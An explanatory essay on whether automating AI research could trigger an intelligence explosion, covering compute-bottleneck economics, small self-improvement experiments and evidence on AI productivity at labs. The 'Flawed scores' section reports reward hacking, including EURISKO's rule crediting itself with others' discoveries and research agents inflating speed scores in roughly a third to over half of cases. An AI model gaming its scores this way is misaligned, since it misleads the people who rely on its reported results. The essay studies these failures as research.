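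An explosion in this sense does not need an r above 1, because the initial jump in speed can be large. Suppose that software efficiency doubles every eight months with human researchers, and that automation cuts this to one month. In the slowing case from earlier, with a β of 0.6, each doubling then takes about 7% longer than the last. Efficiency would still double nine times in the first year, which is six years of progress at the old pace. In the accelerating case, with a β of 0.4, it would double more than 23 times, or almost 16 years of progress, unless it reached a limit first. So with a large initial jump, progress that year could be very fast even if r is slightly below 1. Without the jump, it could be slow even if r is slightly above 1.

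The limits of software are the most speculative part of the simulation. Davidson and Houlden asked various people how far AI could surpass the human brain's efficiency, and had others review the guesses. When readers objected that the resulting range was too narrow, one of the authors agreed in the comments that the real uncertainty is "way bigger". A wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

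## Could computing power, data or time hold the loop back?

AIs that do research need compute both to think and to test their ideas. If AI multiplied the research workforce a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same, all those researchers would compete for the same compute to run experiments. More thinking might make up for this, because researchers could plan experiments better, run smaller ones and stop unpromising ones early. But it might not if the only way to test an idea is to train a large model with it.

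### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. A bakery that runs out of butter can use margarine, but a bakery with one oven gains little from hiring a hundred more bakers. Economists often describe the range between these cases with the constant-elasticity production function. Let C be research compute and L research labour, human or artificial, both starting at 1. If they have equal weight, research effort is

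F = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per worker. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At exactly 1, the formula becomes √(CL). If compute stays fixed, extra labour raises research effort by these factors:

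| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4.3 | about 270 | about 250,000 |

When σ is 0.5, F equals 2/(1/C + 1/L). Extra labour shrinks only the second fraction, so research effort can never more than double.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put F in place of L in Jones's equation and worked out when AI labour could cause an explosion on fixed compute:

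- If σ is above 1, the returns to research, r, must be above 1, as before.
- If σ is exactly 1, AI labour counts only in proportion to its weight, so with equal weights r must be above 2.
- If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. In that case a fixed team of human researchers would also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

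A ceiling would still leave room for some acceleration. Progress would speed up as AI labour grew, then slow down as ideas got harder to find and research effort stopped rising. The growth rate is proportional to F^λ/A^β, so it is back at its starting value by the time efficiency has risen by a factor of F^r. If r is 1.25, this gives:

| σ | Ceiling on research effort | Efficiency gain before growth is back at its starting rate |
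|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 0.71 | 5.7 | 9 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 76 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 | about 5,800 |

The second row is close to an estimate for labour and equipment in US manufacturing. The research group Epoch AI used that estimate to argue that a software explosion would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold, and the table shows the same result.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives several reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research. Economists usually estimate σ from cases in which the ratio of labour to equipment varies about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Their estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, not of making workers cleverer or faster. Over long periods, firms reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful, and fast-thinking AI systems might do this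 in days.

The most persuasive reason is the low ceiling that the manufacturing estimate implies. Taken literally, the estimate means that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress only about sixfold on today's chips. Forethought finds a ceiling below tenfold implausible and considers one above thirtyfold most likely. But this is a judgement, and some AI researchers are less optimistic. Those interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought that abundant AI labour might make progress 2 to 20 times as fast, and that compute for experiments was a likely bottleneck.

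### What four AI companies bought

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ in AI research itself, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If compute and labor are substitutes, the companies should have responded by buying much more compute per employee, and if they are complements, only a little more. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 from 27 observations, one per company per year. This means that each time the relative price of compute halves, a company uses about six times as much of it per employee.

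A second estimate replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. Training runs grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive, even though compute got cheaper. Yet companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments instead of replacing them with staff. The resulting estimate of σ was −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

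The two results differ because they are based on different assumptions about how large an experiment must be to be useful. Suppose a company has enough compute for ten test runs at the scale of its largest model. It buys a hundred times as much compute and builds a model a hundred times as large. If experiments at the old size still show which ideas work, it can now run a thousand of them. If experiments must grow with the model, it can still run only ten. The number of experiments also stays the same if a useful one is only a thousandth of the model's size, as long as that fraction doesn't change.

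The evidence is mixed on whether algorithmic progress requires large experiments. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage grew with scale, so a single test on a small model would have missed most of it. But they estimated that advantage by extending a trend from a series of small models, so several small experiments can sometimes replace a large one. Forethought also points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, which reduced the number of possible experiments near the frontier. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not.

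Neither estimate of σ is reliable. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the first fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make compute and labour complements. They also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They acknowledge that this keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, which is one of the two inputs in the second analysis. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The size of the ratio would not matter if it were constant, but nobody has shown that it was.

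### Cheaper experiments

Critics, including Forethought, object that a fixed amount of compute can support a growing number of experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and train twice as many test models of a given ability. Both inputs double, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and growth accelerates if r is above 1.

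In an online discussion of the paper, Whitfill accepted that high enough returns in both areas would lead to an explosion whether the inputs were substitutes or complements. Whitfill also conceded that the estimate of 2.58 would then be wrong, because it did not account for better algorithms having reduced the effective price of compute.

The argument assumes that the same discoveries make AI systems cheaper to run and experiments cheaper to carry out. If the cost of experiments falls more slowly, they could still hold research back. The argument also fails if experiments must keep up with the best models, because a company that uses its efficiency gains to build better models then needs more demanding experiments. Whitfill suggested that a company might get round this by not enlarging its best model for a while, so that experiments at that level get cheaper.

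Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, start from the middle case, where σ is 1. They estimate that compute takes about two thirds of AI companies' research spending. That leaves a weight of one third for labour, so every estimate of r must be divided by three, which brings all of their estimates below 1. For OpenAI between 2022 and 2025, for instance, r falls from just under 1 to about 0.3.

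They also criticise the equation itself, which sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. With enough researchers, it allows any amount of progress in five minutes, even though some discoveries depend on the results of earlier ones. They would like direct tests, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much the researchers discover. But testing whether the discoveries work at frontier scale would take as much compute as a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford.

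### Training runs that take months

However fast AI researchers think, they have to wait about three months for a leading model to finish training. If training always took that long, growth could not reach infinity in a finite time, as Ord showed, but it could still be extremely fast. If every run made AI ten times more efficient, four runs a year would make it 10,000 times more efficient.

Companies can also use better algorithms to shorten the runs. If efficiency doubles, they can train a model of the same ability in half the time, or a better model in the same time. Suppose a company starts a new run whenever efficiency doubles, and splits each gain evenly between a shorter run and a better model. The runs then take 3 months, 2.1, 1.5 and so on, each about 29% shorter than the last. Together they take at most just over ten months, however many there are. In this example, training would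 add most of a year to the explosion but would not prevent it.

In practice, training runs could not keep getting shorter forever, and a company would still need time to test each model. But many improvements don't need a new large run. Within days or weeks, developers can change a finished model's further training, its scaffold or how it uses compute.

### Data

More efficient training helps only if there is useful data to learn from. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. They think filtering the data for the large training run gives only a one-time boost. The supply of data for later training can grow more easily, and AI systems could help produce it. But a 2024 study of language models found that most algorithmic progress had the same effect as more data, which suggests that data need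 not become a bottleneck.

Optimists expect AI itself to solve the data problem. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a scenario in which automated researchers take a few months to generate synthetic data and learning environments for their successors, and to develop an algorithm that learns as efficiently as people do. Synthetic data already work well when a program can check the answers. Generating reliable practice in running a factory or winning over a sceptical customer is much harder, because only real-world results can show whether an attempt worked.

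So a shortage of data might make the acceleration uneven rather than stop it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. The software loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could keep getting better at programming, mathematics and designing AI while improving much more slowly at everything else.

### Judgement and checking

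If people still have to choose what to work on, they will eventually become the bottleneck. Suppose a research project takes ten days, and people spend one of those days deciding what to try and interpreting the results. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the project would still take a day, so research could become at most ten times as fast.

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert considers judgement the hard part. Lambert expects AI agents to do well at improving a single measure, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together and track many measures at once. Lambert writes that more than 90% of the difficulty in further training a leading model lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. AutoML, a field that used algorithms to search for better model designs, had earlier attracted immense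 hype.

But AI's judgement is improving too. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison of AI and human decisions in AI research. The Claude models released in 2025 beat the human choice 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Making better individual decisions doesn't prove that a model could set a laboratory's direction for a year, but it weakens the case that judgement is a permanent barrier.

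The difficulty of checking improvements may matter more. Researchers can easily tell whether a change makes a finished model run faster, but they may need a large training run to tell whether a new internal design is better. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to speed up the first kind of work more than the second. They also warn that AI agents working alone may quickly run out of easy improvements.

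The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI has gone from failing at simple sums to solving a Millennium Prize problem in three years. In every field where models could check their answers and practise thousands of times, they surpassed the best people within a few years. AI research does produce objective scores that a model could practise on, but some of it needs tests at frontier scale. Unlike checking a formal proof, these tests can take months and an enormous amount of compute, so compute still largely limits how fast that kind of research can be checked.

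### Chips, power and capital

A loop that relied only on better software would not need more chips, but AI progress so far has relied heavily on them. According to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the world's AI computing capacity now grows about 3.3-fold a year. Growth in training compute will therefore have to slow eventually unless the supply of chips grows faster.

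Money could run out as well. A budget that triples every year goes from a thousandth of the world's output to all of it in just over six years, unless output grows too. Power supply is another limit, and so is local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

The usual reply is that more capable models earn more revenue, which companies can spend on chips, power and data. This is already happening, but AI companies still get most of their money from investors, who are betting on future capabilities. A period of slow progress could therefore reduce the supply of compute just when companies need it most.

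### Naam's case against an explosion

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam discusses several of these limits in a guest essay, *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026). He expects AI to improve extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology, but sees no sign of a sudden explosion any time soon. The blogger Noah Smith, who published the essay, summarises its four main arguments in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

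Naam first argues from OpenAI's data that AI can automate only short chunks of the research process. That fits the evidence on messy work better than the evidence on well-defined problems. Cunningham and colleagues summarise company tests in which models rarely solved complex debugging problems but generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, and forty hours is not a short chunk. Even if Naam is right about today's systems, we still wouldn't know where they will stop improving.

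Naam next argues that research has diminishing returns, so each gain in capability speeds up research by less than the one before. Most people who expect an explosion also accept that ideas get harder to find. Diminishing returns rule out an explosion only if they outweigh the growth of the AI workforce, and estimates of r are too uncertain to show that they do.

Naam also argues that keeping up the pace of AI progress takes exponentially more compute and money. This is the best supported of the four arguments. According to Smith, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas likewise found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. Rising costs are a serious problem for companies that hope to continue the trend by spending more, but they are weaker evidence about a future AI workforce, because better algorithms also make that workforce cheaper to run.

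The claim that AI progress has not accelerated has held up worst. Garicano and Imas accept that it has accelerated. In November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's progress had sped up in late 2025, and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Naam also calculates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. This figure draws on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, which measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale built from many benchmark scores. In their model, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself when a 4.5-point gain also doubles research effort, which means each point must raise effort by roughly 15%.

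Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic engineers estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive, which works out at 9% per point. At that rate the loop falls short by a factor of only 1.7, but Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. A shortfall of five to ten times would mean that AI had made research about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, which is plausible because technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

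But the threshold depends heavily on r. If r is 2.1, the highest value in the earlier table of efficiency estimates, research effort needs to rise by about 7% per point, and the engineers' estimate would exceed that. If r is 0.27, the lowest value, effort needs to rise by 57% per point. Naam's figure is therefore one reasonable estimate among several that differ widely.

In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel would greatly increase what AI can do. Ho and Whitfill's point about discoveries that have to happen in sequence supports this. But AI researchers could also work faster than human ones, and Patel estimates that today's systems work at about ten times human speed. This would speed up the thinking in such a sequence, but not the experiments between ideas.

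### Which limits would stop the loop?

The acceleration would stop if research depends on an input that the loop neither produces more of nor reduces the need for. Compute would be such an input if σ is below 1 and useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Human judgement would be another if people have to do even one essential step. A shortage of data from the outside world could stop the acceleration of broad abilities while narrow ones kept improving. Any of these limits might take effect only after large gains. With a σ of 0.91, for instance, efficiency could rise by a factor of thousands before growth fell back to its original rate.

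Long training runs would mostly just slow the loop, because better algorithms can shorten them. The need to test ideas in large experiments would also mostly just slow it, provided that researchers can learn to predict the results from small ones. Slower growth in chips, power and capital would not stop a software loop that is strong enough to accelerate by itself, though the loop would lose that outside help. But if the software loop can accelerate only with help from the chip loops, a lasting shortage of electricity or money would end the acceleration.

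## What happens when an AI system is set to improve itself?

Researchers have built small versions of the feedback loop and let them run for days or weeks. In nearly all of them, a program proposes a change, tests it, scores the result, keeps the change if the score went up, and repeats.

Karpathy's autoresearch, from March 2026, is about the simplest example. A person writes the instructions, and an AI agent edits about 630 lines of code that train a small language model on a single chip, according to the announcement reposted by Garry's List. Each training run lasts exactly five minutes. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that the agent tried roughly 700 changes in about two days and kept about 20. Together, these cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy had not found them by hand, and called them real but not ground-breaking. Karpathy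 expects the method to work for any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

### What the loop can change

Autoresearch improves a small model that does none of the research, so the loop does not feed back into the agent. Other experiments change the system that does the work, or something it depends on:

- The scaffold around a model, including any memory it keeps. This is the easiest part to change, because it consists of text and code and the effects show up at once.
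- The training data. In a method called STaR, which Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, include in their survey, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, a filter selects the useful examples, and the model trains on them before writing more.
- The weights. In 2026 two research groups let models edit their own.
- The code and chips used for training. OpenAI has reported gains of up to about 14% in chip design, on a measure that combines power, performance and area, according to Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview.

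If successive generations of a model learn from unfiltered machine-written text, they lose variety and get worse. Zhang and colleagues discuss this risk, known as model collapse.

### A test for compounding

The gains compound only if the improved version is better at making the next improvement, not just better at the task. A rising score does not show this. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets out a formal test of compounding, in which the new version must achieve a comparable further improvement with less work than its predecessor needed, or a greater one with the same resources.

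Suppose an agent spends 100 trials raising its score from 50 to 60, and the new version spends 100 trials getting from 60 to 65. The new version may still be the better improver, because the second gain may have been harder. To find out, researchers can give both versions the same agent to improve and the same number of trials. If the old version raises that agent's score only from 60 to 63, while the new one raises it to 65, the new version is the better improver. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes a control of this kind, which keeps the original improver while the rest of the system gets better.

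Passing the test does not guarantee acceleration, since the gains in this example still shrank from 10 points to 5. The agent that performs best is also not necessarily the best at making improvements. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes how the Huxley–Gödel Machine judges an agent by the quality of its descendants for this reason.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

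The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests. The system starts with one coding agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two simple tools. At each step, an agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version then takes a programming test and joins an archive if it can still edit code. Later steps can start from any version in the archive, including weak ones, but the program favours those with high scores and few descendants.

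After 80 steps, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of a set of tasks from real Python projects, up from 20%. In a separate run on tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had built a more precise editing tool and a routine that makes several attempts and picks the best. These features also raised the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which played no part in the run, from 19% to 59.5%, so they helped more than one model.

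Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran the control, in which the original agent made every change. Scores improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that improved versions are better at making further improvements. But the original agent was deliberately basic. It could view and replace only whole files, so it had an obvious way to get better at editing itself. The model's weights, the tests and the rules for choosing versions all stayed fixed, so this kind of gain probably runs out once the agent's tools are good.

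*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the cycle to research. Its system, AIDE² from the company Weco AI, has two levels. An inner agent works on problems such as training a model to reach a target, with a fixed budget for each. An outer agent reads the results and rewrites the inner agent's code. The system keeps a rewrite only if the new code does better on data that the inner agent cannot see.

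The system ran unattended for eight days. It produced 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's commercial agent, which took people about two years to develop, scores 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the commercial one on four other benchmarks, including a weather forecasting task unlike anything in the run.

The comparison between eight days and two years overstates what the loop achieved, because the loop relied on the two years of human work. The outer agent that wrote all 99 rewrites was the commercial agent itself, running on Claude Opus 4.7. That agent did not change during the run. The seven accepted rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, two of them in the first six steps. In two repeat runs, only two and four rewrites were accepted.

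Srikanth and colleagues then tested for compounding directly, in what they call an ignition test. They put the best agent from the first 50 steps in the outer role and compared it with the commercial agent in the same role. Both tried to improve the same inner agent, in three runs of 50 steps each. The average final scores were 0.780 for the new agent and 0.782 for the commercial one. The new agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the commercial one. This might mean it improves things faster, but the results varied too much between runs to tell. A conclusive test would have been too expensive.

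### Models that edit their own weights

A scaffold can only make better use of the model inside it. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to those weights in a programming session. The model could run itself up to 20 times, compare its internal activity on answers it finished with that on answers it didn't, and overwrite weights with values it chose. The software blocked ordinary training.

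In eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew the other five. The best edit raised one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type, which increased the model's accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems by 6.6 percentage points, to 63.8%. Much of this gain seems to come from the model finishing more of its answers. The original model sometimes repeats itself until it runs out of space, in one case writing the same sentence 549 times, and fewer answers ran out of space after the edit. The edit was useful, but it probably did not make the model much better at mathematics or at editing models.

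Every session also started from the original weights, so the edits did not build on each other. Smaller models in the same family failed to improve themselves. The one with 2 billion weights made no edit, and the one with 9 billion reduced its own accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Successful self-editing may therefore need a minimum level of ability, which larger models might exceed by a wide margin.

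Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, let the edits accumulate. In each generation, a similar model writes eight candidate edits, and the program tests them on 500 hidden problems and merges the best into the weights. The edited model then writes the next eight. The gains over five generations were 1.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0 points, so they did not grow. On a separate set of problems, accuracy rose from 76.3% to 77.75%. Zhang and Li did not try having the original model write all the edits, so their results cannot show whether the edited models were better editors than the original.

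### Changes that reach the next model

Unlike these experiments, AlphaEvolve changed how developers train a leading model. The system, introduced in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), pairs Gemini models with automatic evaluators. The models modify the better programs in a population, and an evaluator scores the results. People usually supply the evaluator, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025).

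AlphaEvolve improved a program that splits up the large matrix multiplications used to train Gemini. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the new version ran 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by about 1%. AlphaEvolve also found a better scheduling rule for Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide compute.

AlphaEvolve therefore shortened the training of the models it runs on, but this feedback is weak. A saving of one per cent on a three-month training run is about a day, and doubling the speed of training would take about 70 such savings. The saving also does not make the next Gemini better at finding faster programs, except by freeing a little compute.

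### The cost of checking

AlphaEvolve could test its ideas with little computation by timing a program, but agents that change their own scaffolds have to run whole sets of tasks to find out whether a change helped. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) measured how much processing this takes in *The RSI Tax*, using two series of 105 and 89 software tasks. In three methods that search for better scaffolds or skills, checking accounted for 75% to 94% of the text that the models processed for self-improvement. Self-improvement as a whole always used more text than the tasks themselves.

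In a much simpler method, the model revised one short note about its failures every four tasks, with no checking. This was at least as accurate as the three elaborate methods and used about two thirds less text in total. The comparison gives an advantage to methods that use little text, because in a series of about a hundred tasks, each change has few later tasks to benefit. A company that used an improved agent millions of times could justify far more checking.

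Some of the checking may also be unnecessary. ELITE, a system from November 2026, reads the code of several candidates and merges the features that fit together, without scoring the candidates on tasks during the run. According to Huxiu, this raised a coding agent's score from 60% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% in the same comparison but took about nine times as long.

### Flawed scores

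A self-improving system can make more errors and cheat more when it is checked less. In 1981 Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that wrote and revised its own rules of thumb and won a national war-game tournament two years running. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese history of the field, describes how one of these rules reached almost the highest possible rating without discovering anything, by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a discovery.

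This is now called reward hacking, and it affects modern agents too. Srikanth and colleagues had their agents write fast code for graphics chips. The agents could see only how fast the code ran by itself, and the researchers then tested whether the speed-up held in real training programs. By this measure, the starting agent of AIDE² hacked its score in 55% of cases, the final agent in 32% and the commercial agent in 39%. The fall is encouraging because nothing in the loop selected for it. AIDE² also repaired a faulty scoring script instead of exploiting it. But at a rate of 32%, someone still has to catch a great many false improvements.

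A loop can also keep changes that scored well only by luck. Suppose 100 changes all make no difference, and each score is typically off by one point. The best of them will look about 2.5 points better than the original, and the loop will keep it. A later change that adds a real point may then look worse by comparison. Karpathy's agent counted changes to the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, among its improvements. Zhang and Li's results could have the same problem. If their scores were typically off by half a point, the best of eight useless edits would appear to gain about 0.7 points, as much as their second-largest gain. The rise on the separate problems is better evidence, because those problems were not used to choose the edits.

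Hidden tests and repeated runs reduce these errors, but they make checking take more work, and they have to come from outside the loop. Zhang and colleagues note in their review of self-improving systems that models often make their answers worse when they revise them without outside feedback.

### The apple-picking model

The same review finds that most self-improvement loops level off quickly. Cunningham and Shetty offer an explanation that compares possible improvements to apples on a tree. The AI agent is like a robot that picks quickly and cheaply but can reach only the lower branches. A person is slower but can eventually reach every apple.

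Let s be the share of apples within the robot's reach, x the money spent on people and y the money spent on robots. If robots find the low apples ten times as fast for the same money, the share of apples left on the tree is

s·e^(−x−10y) + (1 − s)·e^(−x)

The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick. If 60% of the apples are low, then:

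| Money spent | Apples left with robots only | Apples left with people only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 43% | 74% |
| 1 | 40% | 37% |
| 3 | 40% | 5% |

The robots are far ahead at first but stall at 40%. The best plan is to spend the first 0.26 on robots and the rest on people. After that, people pick the remaining apples at the same proportional rate as they would have without robots. So the agents produce a jump in progress, whereas most models of AI research predict a lasting increase in its speed. Running twice as many agents doesn't produce a second jump. In spring 2026, Cunningham and Shetty estimated the jump on well-studied problems at between a week and a month of professional work.

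A public contest to train a model as good as GPT-2 in the shortest time fits this picture. Over 77 records, the time fell from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Muon, a new training method invented by people, cut the time by 21%, while two typical AI contributions cut it by about 1% each. Agents have improved since then, but this also fits the picture, because each new generation can find harder improvements before it also stalls.

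In a second version of the model, the robot eats the apples and grows. Suppose one harvest makes it 10 cm taller, and the apples within those extra 10 cm make it another 12 cm taller. The gains then keep increasing. If the second gain is only 8 cm, and later gains shrink in the same proportion, the robot grows by 50 cm in all and stops. The outcome depends on how many apples hang just above the robot's current reach. Self-improvement could therefore stall at a bare stretch of the tree, even with plenty of fruit higher up, and resume once people have helped the robot past the gap.

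Cunningham and Shetty present this version of the model as a proof of concept, and nobody has measured how the possible improvements (the model's apples) are spread. The model also assumes a fixed number of them. If improvements combine to make new ones possible, more will keep appearing in areas the AI has already searched, and progress could stall much later.

### Compounding at full scale

So far, the evidence for compounding consists of one control experiment with a favourable result and one inconclusive test. The Darwin Gödel Machine made more progress when its improver also improved, though it started from a very low level. When AIDE²'s improved agent took over the job of improving agents, it did about as well as the agent that had produced it. Neither system could change its underlying model, and the two other systems that edited weights made small changes to a model that was already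 trained.

Small loops could underestimate or overestimate what a company could achieve. They may stall early because the model inside them stays the same, whereas a company can train a new one. But they also work on problems that a computer can score in minutes or hours, an advantage that a company would lose. A company could run the ignition test at full scale by giving an old model and a new one the same training code and compute, then training a large model with what each found. Every comparison would take months, and three runs on each side were not enough for AIDE².

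## How much more do AI researchers get done with AI?

There is already some evidence about how much AI helps the people who build large models. It concerns four quantities that are easy to confuse:

- the share of code that AI writes
- the amount of code that each engineer produces
- the amount of research that each person gets done (the factor by which AI raises this is called uplift)
- the speed of AI progress as a whole

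Suppose an engineer used to spend half the day coding and write 100 lines. The engineer now merges 200 lines a day, 180 of them written by AI. AI's share of the code has risen from zero to 90%, but the amount of code has only doubled. Research output less than doubles, because AI doesn't help with the other half of the engineer's work. If the two halves combine in the same way as compute and labour do when σ is 1, output rises by a factor of √2, or about 1.41.

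Overall progress also depends on compute for experiments. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, quotes a rough split by Ryan Greenblatt that gives people's work a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45. With these weights, when AI writes 90% of the code, progress is 1.41^0.55, or 1.21, times as fast. If half of the extra lines are padding, it is only 1.12 times as fast.

A writer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research similarly guessed that engineers would probably be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of very low-value code. A reader objected that engineers at good companies are still responsible for the quality of what they merge. That responsibility is a reasonable safeguard against bad code, but it does less to keep out working code that nobody much needed.

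### Figures from the companies

As of May 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 80% of its merged code to Claude, up from the low single digits before it launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. That figure covers only lines that reach production, and the company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more for all code, including scripts and experiments.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Most of that increase was recent. According to Kwa, the figure was 2.5 times the 2024 level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic says the 8-fold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Human review of all this code has also become a new bottleneck at the company.

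In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, an index of how much of its AI R&D Claude carries out. The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and grouped them into categories. Claude looked into how staff did these tasks, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in them on a scale Epoch AI had proposed, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works entirely by itself). At AL4, AI leads the work, meaning it can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise.

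By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It did none of the measured work entirely by itself, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

The index is more informative than a share of code because it covers research as well as coding, but it does not measure how much more research gets done. A task counts as led by Claude whether Claude takes a tenth as long as a person would or just as long. A modest improvement could also move many tasks from "collaborating" to "leading" at about the same time, so the index can jump even if the work changes gradually. The index also relies on Claude's ratings of itself.

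Anthropic's comparison of AI and human research decisions is weaker evidence than it first looks. Anthropic chose the 129 moments behind Claude Mythos Preview's 64% because the researcher was about to take a detour. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, a Claude judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

OpenAI publishes similar figures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) lists contributor productivity, the speed of experiments, and how often people have to step in during tasks of different lengths. The hundredfold rise in the share of research compute that OpenAI's coding agents use is a measure of cost, so it suggests that the company finds the agents worth paying for but doesn't show how much research they add. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's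 chief executive, Sam Altman, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028.

### Two trials with developers

None of these figures comes from comparing the same work with and without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 to make that comparison. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug reports and feature requests, in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet through the code editor Cursor.

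The developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. Beforehand, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of almost 40%.

This result is now out of date as a measure of what AI can do. The trial was also a hard test for AI, because the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had high standards, and the developers already knew them very well. It is still the best reason to distrust developers' own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

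METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the new recruits, tasks took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

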